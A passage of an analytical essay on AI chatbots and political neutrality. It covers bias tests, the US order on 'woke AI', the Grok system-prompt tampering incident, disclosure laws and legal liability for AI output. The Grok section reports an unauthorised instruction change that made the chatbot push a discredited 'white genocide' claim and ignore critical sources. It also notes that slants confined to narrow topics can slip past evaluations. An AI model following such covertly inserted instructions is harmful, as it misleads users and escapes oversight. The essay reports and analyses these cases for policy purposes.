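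Anthropic's constitution has a rule for this. Claude should assess Anthropic's conduct and policy positions as candidly as anyone else's. Outsiders could test whether it does, because the companies disagree with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI's president, for example, have backed rival political networks on AI safeguards. If F is how favourably a model describes a proposal, the test would be:

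[F(Claude, AI safety bill) − F(GPT, AI safety bill)] − [F(Claude, unrelated bill) − F(GPT, unrelated bill)]

The second bracket removes any general difference between the models, such as one favouring legislation of every kind more strongly. A clearly positive result would suggest that the models lean towards their makers' positions, but it wouldn't prove that anyone intended this, since a model could pick up its maker's outlook from training documents. OpenAI and Anthropic published overall scores in 2025 without separate results for such questions, which probably make up a small part of any general test.

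### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has given companies a financial reason to measure neutrality. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means models should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means models should be non-partisan and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

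The order applies to federal purchases and does not prohibit companies from selling a partisan chatbot to the public. But companies generally train one model for everybody, so in practice it is hard to separate what they sell to the government from what they sell to the public. They also had little time to wait for details. OpenAI's evaluation appeared less than three months after the order, and Anthropic's appeared the following month.

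The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report whose headline described it as a mandate for vendors to measure political bias. The guidance works mainly through contracts and paperwork, and agencies must obtain documents such as a vendor's acceptable use policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, including bias test results and information about system prompts. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. The guidance sets no passing score, which is sensible because results depend so much on the test.

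Critics object that the order itself isn't neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out of AI and includes systemic racism and unconscious bias among its examples, but it names no conservative equivalent. A vendor that wants to keep a contract could reasonably conclude that a leftward slant is riskier than a rightward one. Supporters can reply that most studies have found a leftward slant, so any rule against bias would mostly affect that side at first, though a neutral rule would have had the same effect without listing those ideas.

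The two principles can also conflict, as they did when America.gov's chatbot began declining to say who won the 2020 election. Refusing offends supporters of either party less than an answer would, but it violates the principle of truth-seeking, since the result is a matter of record.

### Grok and the altered instructions

The best-known case of tampering came from inside an AI company. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering posts on X about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court had dismissed as imaginary a few months earlier. When some users asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to treat the claim as real. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are often made up, so this reply was weak evidence until xAI confirmed most of it. The company said someone had changed Grok's system prompt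 without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May to make it respond in a particular way on a political topic.

xAI didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock. It had blamed an employee for an earlier change too. In February 2025 Grok's instructions had briefly told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

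People noticed the May change to Grok's instructions because it affected answers to questions that weren't about South Africa. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, Grok would have given a slanted answer to the few people who asked and looked normal to everyone else. The companies' tests would probably miss a change like that, since a test of 150 topics can't detect a slant on a topic it doesn't cover. A company can also change the prompt the day after its model passes a test.

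Publishing prompts helps with the second problem. Neumann and colleagues could trace xAI's edits of July 2025 because the company had begun publishing its prompts. However, readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and they can't tell from it what the company did in training.

Subtle tampering may not achieve much, though. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could shift many opinions only by persuading people openly, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. Their result applies less to a slant that appears only when users raise a subject themselves.

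### What companies should do about it

Companies would have a strong reason to stop their models from endorsing candidates if an AI label gave a recommendation extra weight. Most of the evidence suggests that the label doesn't make arguments more persuasive, but nobody has tested its effect on endorsements given without arguments. Caution is reasonable even without proof of a label effect, because users lose little when a chatbot withholds endorsements. It can still explain where the candidates stand and how each compares with the user's own priorities. One model also advises many people at once, so its mistakes wouldn't cancel out.

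Stopping a chatbot from stating opinions does much less to limit its influence if the content of its answers does most of the persuading. A chatbot that never writes "vote yes" can still give five reasons for yes and three for no. Companies should therefore put at least as much effort into checking the claims, omissions and sources in ordinary answers as into removing statements of opinion. For example, when a chatbot relies on a party's website, it could name the party in the sentence that uses the information rather than only behind a link.

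Hiding an opinion could make slanted content more effective. People who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party gave its arguments about a quarter less weight. A conservative reader has the chance to make the same adjustment if a left-leaning model discloses its leaning, but not if it presents itself as impartial. This is a good reason for companies to publish what they know about their models' leanings. It is a weaker reason to have a model state its politics in conversation, because its stated opinion can change with the wording or the user, so the disclosure would often be wrong.

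DiGiuseppe and Robison think developers will need to manage how users perceive bias. They worry that otherwise the benefits of accurate corrections will go mainly to people who trust the chatbot. That is a real concern, but perception is easier to improve than accuracy. A company could make its chatbot seem less biased by giving blander answers that contain the same errors.

A model's reputation for neutrality is also useful to political campaigners. A campaign gains more by announcing that a chatbot known for impartiality supports its bill than by announcing that a party newspaper does. The more reliably a model stays out of politics, the more significant an apparent exception seems, and campaigners can produce exceptions by trying repeatedly. If a company cuts the share of answers in which its model endorses a bill from 10% to 1%, the chance of getting at least one endorsement in 20 attempts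 falls from 88% to 18%, but making 200 attempts raises it back to 87%. Better training therefore makes an endorsement harder to get without preventing it, and may make it more useful to the campaign.

Companies could reduce that value by making quotations easy to check. When a clip spreads, the developer could ask the model the same question a thousand times without the campaigner's preparation and publish how often each answer appears, so that reporters could quote those frequencies instead of another single answer. It could also link to the complete conversation, including any custom instructions. Anthropic could have run this test on the question about a moratorium on data centres, although its interest in the subject would have been a reason to let an outsider do it.

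### Whether neutrality is possible

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality in AI is impossible, because people make choices at every stage, from collecting data to judging answers. A chatbot that writes about immigration must call people "undocumented", "illegal" or something else, and each word will sound partisan to someone. The political centre also differs between countries. Universal public health insurance divides Americans but is barely controversial in Britain, so a model that gives both sides equal space will look balanced in the United States and eccentric in Britain.

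OpenAI has been careful about what it promises. In January 2025 it removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on AI in the American economy. A spokesperson described the change as streamlining, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). In October OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. This is an aim, so it commits the company to less than saying that ChatGPT is unbiased would.

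Fisher and colleagues still propose ways to approximate neutrality. This seems right, because people can tell a judge who gives both parties equal time from one who doesn't, even though every judge has opinions. Companies can likewise measure and improve how equally their models treat opposite requests, even if nobody can define a neutral answer to a single question. Equal treatment also leaves users to choose a side for themselves. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not wanting its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It calls benefiting humanity the company's goal, and wants its models to follow instructions within the limits it sets, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

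The accusation of evasiveness is harder to answer. Someone who asks a well-informed friend about a ballot measure would be annoyed to get only a list of arguments for each side. Always answering this way also implies that every question has two equally good answers, which misleads people when one side has much better evidence. Anthropic's distinction between disputes over values and questions with clear evidence resolves the easy cases. For example, a chatbot should state who won an election but can decline to take a side on abortion.

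Many political questions combine evidence and values. Whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs is partly a matter of evidence, on which economists disagree, while whether a certain number of lost jobs would be acceptable in return for higher wages is a matter of values. A useful answer would report the range of estimates, state which are better supported, and show which values lead to which conclusion, leaving the reader to decide. That is more informative than listing each side's arguments, but it exposes the company to complaints from the side with weaker evidence.

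Somebody still has to decide which questions count as settled, and that decision has political consequences. The people who write companies' training instructions now make it, mostly in private. Companies could publish a list of the contested questions on which they train a model to state an answer, with the evidence for each, and invite challenges. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's method provides another check, because it uses ratings from both parties' supporters instead of the company's own idea of the centre. But ratings don't show whether an answer is true. If most people in both parties believed that rent control increased the supply of housing, an accurate chatbot would have to contradict them.

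## Disclosure laws and responsibility for what an AI says

AI companies can change their neutrality rules at any time, so voters can rely on getting information about a political AI only if the law requires it. Existing laws often require someone to disclose that a machine is speaking, and sometimes who paid to spread its words. They almost never require anyone to disclose who gave the machine its instructions, which a voter might also want to know.

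### The European Union's rules

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027 but kept the original date for these duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

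The European Commission's *Article 50* requires a company that provides a chatbot to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The company must also mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must disclose this, and so must those that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest.

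The duty to label text has a large exception for text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission (2026) adds that the reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the grammar. A European party that published a speech with a chatbot's note left in it, like the one Bill Oliver read out in New Brunswick, would struggle to show that anyone had reviewed the speech.

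The guidelines also apply the duty to identify a chatbot only to direct conversations. If a European politician filmed an interview with a chatbot like Bernie Sanders's, its provider would have to tell the politician, but not the viewers, that the chatbot was an AI. The viewers would know anyway, because a campaign that presents an AI as an independent voice wants people to know it is a machine. Article 50 mainly addresses a different case, machines that people might mistake for humans.

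The European Commission goes further for AI agents, saying they should disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. An agent that emails voters for a party would have to name the party, but would not have to reveal what the party had told it to write.

A separate European Union law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), deals with the money behind political advertising. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Every political advertisement must name its sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor. A longer notice gives the amounts paid and whether the money came from inside the EU. The sponsor has to be a person or an organisation, so a party can't name a chatbot instead.

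However, this regulation requires advertisers to disclose AI only if they use it to target or deliver the advertisement, not if it wrote the words. It also exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity. A politician's unpaid post quoting a chatbot probably wouldn't need a label either, because the labelling duty falls on businesses that sell advertising services, not on platforms that host posts for free.

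### California and the other American states

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and influence a purchase or a vote. Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) notes that a "bot" is an account that runs with almost no human involvement. A campaign worker who pastes a chatbot's text into a personal account is therefore not using a bot.

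A later California bill, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves before any interaction and answer truthfully when people ask what they are (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 410*, 2025). It stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

No federal law specifically covered deepfakes in campaign advertisements as of June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). In August, Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported that 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect. WashU Law's *Political Media* describes disclosure as the usual approach. California's AB 2355, for example, requires political committees to disclose when AI generated or substantially altered an advertisement. Minnesota instead bans unauthorised deepfakes intended to hurt a candidate or influence an election, even if they are labelled.

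Many of these laws apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election and cover content that shows candidates saying or doing things they never did. They would not cover a genuine recording of a chatbot praising a candidate, although a rule as broad as AB 2355 might if the recording appeared in a paid advertisement.

| Rule | Reveals that a machine is speaking | Reveals who paid | Reveals who instructed it |
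|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, with exceptions | No | Only whom an AI agent acts for |
| EU political advertising regulation | No | Yes | Names the sponsor, not the instructions |
| California's bot law | Yes, if the user wants to avoid liability | No | No |
| State laws on campaign deepfakes | Usually | No, though campaign finance laws often do | No |

Courts have permanently blocked two state laws on free speech grounds after the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged them. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The other was a California law on deceptive election content, separate from AB 2355. California appealed, and in March 2026 the Montana First Amendment Society (2026) and two other groups filed a brief supporting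 the Babylon Bee.

### Informing people and protecting them

A label can tell people that an AI wrote a message without making the message less persuasive. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive they found the message. The team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), concludes that labels may improve transparency but need to be combined with other measures, such as media literacy education.

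Labelling AI-generated images does reduce belief in what they imply, so by requiring labels on deepfakes, the states have at least put them where they are most likely to protect people.

For written arguments, an unchanged opinion isn't necessarily a failure. The European Commission describes the purpose of telling people about a chatbot as helping them calibrate their trust. If an AI gives good reasons for free bus travel, a reader who learns that an AI wrote them has no reason to reject them. A label improves calibration if it weakens false messages more than true ones:

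[Y(false, no label) − Y(false, AI label)] − [Y(true, no label) − Y(true, AI label)] > 0

An AI label probably does badly on this test because it doesn't indicate which claims are false. Gallegos and colleagues could not check this because they had corrected the factual errors in their messages before anyone read them.

People may also want to know when AI is being used, for reasons unrelated to their opinion on the issue. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people considered it less acceptable for a campaign to use a chatbot than a human. Voters can act on that disapproval only if the campaign tells them about the chatbot, but the disapproval also gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. Kuckuk (2025), presenting research on AI labels to Vermont legislators, warned that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. Without good enforcement, that harm would fall only on honest campaigns.

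### The case for disclosing more

People seem to care more about whose side a chatbot is on than about the fact that it is a machine. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a persuasive chatbot's instructions as well as an AI label, its effect fell by about half, while the label alone made no difference. Although those instructions included an order to hide the chatbot's goal, the result supports a stronger rule than labelling, one that requires anyone who cites an AI's view in politics to disclose who operated the AI, what instructions it had and the full conversation.

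Disclosing the operator's name identifies who could have biased the AI's answers. The instructions show whether anyone tried to, and the transcript reveals leading questions, pressure and inconvenient answers. Sanders's video included Claude's first answer on the moratorium, which some later summaries left out, but it didn't show whether Claude had received any instructions before filming.

Even a complete transcript may have been picked from many attempts, so the publisher should also give the number of attempts, the model version and the date. Publishers could lie about the number, but others could check it by repeating the conversation. If the model endorsed a bill in only 2% of repeated conversations, a campaign that claimed to have got the endorsement on its first attempt would have had a 1 in 50 chance of doing so.

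Few voters would read a long system prompt, but journalists and rival campaigns would, and a one-line summary could serve everyone else. Companies may object that their instructions are trade secrets, though xAI has published Grok's. Privacy is a better objection, because someone who discusses an abortion with a chatbot shouldn't have to publish the conversation to mention the chatbot's opinion of an abortion law. The duty to disclose should therefore apply to campaigns, officeholders and paid advertisers, who could remove private details.

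In the United States, such a rule would also have to survive a free speech challenge, and it would have the best chance if it covered only paid advertisements. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld requirements to disclose who was behind political advertisements. Requiring disclosure of the instructions given to a chatbot would go further than that ruling, and a court might find it too burdensome. Newspapers and broadcasters can already refuse to quote a chatbot's political views until they have seen the whole conversation.

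### Whether an AI's output is protected speech

American law doesn't recognise an AI as having free speech rights of its own, so the dispute is about the rights of the companies that make it and the people who use it. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment generally protects what AI systems write. In their view, companies have rights as the systems' creators, and users have rights to receive information and to use the software to express themselves. Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that a model's output doesn't communicate its developers' ideas, because the model can write almost anything and they don't know in advance what it will write.

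The leading court decision comes from a non-political case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

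The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not provide a final answer. Conway left open whether AI output has any protection, although people sometimes cite the case as a ruling that it has none. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

Whether a chatbot's words count as anyone's speech would make little difference to a politician who posts them, because the post is the politician's own expression. It would matter much more for chatbots that talk to voters directly. If a state prohibited these chatbots from endorsing candidates, and their endorsements counted as the company's speech, the state would be restricting political opinion, which American courts protect most strongly. If the endorsements were nobody's speech, users might still have a right to hear them. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by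 mail from abroad, without relying on any right of the foreign sender.

In March 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether an AI system that generates "false and harmful political content" should count as "an autonomous speaker under freedom of speech principles" rather than "a tool used by humans" (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026).

| Strength of opinion | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
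| Strong | 27.0% | 6.0% |
| Moderate | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Slight | 5.8% | 8.8% |

The remaining 31.4% took neither side. People who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by about two to one (45% to 23%), but they weren't a majority. The question also combines protection with responsibility, so someone might agree because they want to protect the AI's output or because they want to blame the AI for it. The words "false and harmful" probably made protection less appealing, so the poll doesn't show what people think about ordinary political statements by an AI.

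### Who takes the blame

Calling an AI independent encourages people to treat it as the author of its words, although nobody can sue it, fine it or vote it out. If a campaign leaflet accurately quotes a chatbot's false claim that a rival candidate took bribes, the campaign can say it only reported what an impartial AI had found, and the developer can blame the campaign's prompts.

Someone who repeats another's false accusation is usually still responsible for it. But under American libel law, a candidate who sues has to prove that the publisher knew the accusation was false or had serious doubts about it. A campaign that repeated a chatbot's accusation could answer that it trusted the chatbot. The more neutral and knowledgeable people believe AI to be, the more plausible that excuse becomes.

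Warnings meant to inform users can also help protect developers in court. ChatGPT once falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

Companies can't always avoid responsibility by blaming their AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

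Politicians can benefit from the same confusion even when the law is clear. Albania's decree makes Edi Rama responsible for Diella, the AI minister, but people may still blame Diella for a bad contract. Americans in Jungherr and colleagues' experiments on deceptive campaigning seemed to blame the technology more than the party that used it.

People could still be held responsible for what an AI says even if it made its own decisions. Employees make their own decisions, yet employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause at work. A legislature could likewise hold a campaign liable for what its chatbot tells voters, and a developer liable for faults it built in, without first deciding whether the chatbot is autonomous.
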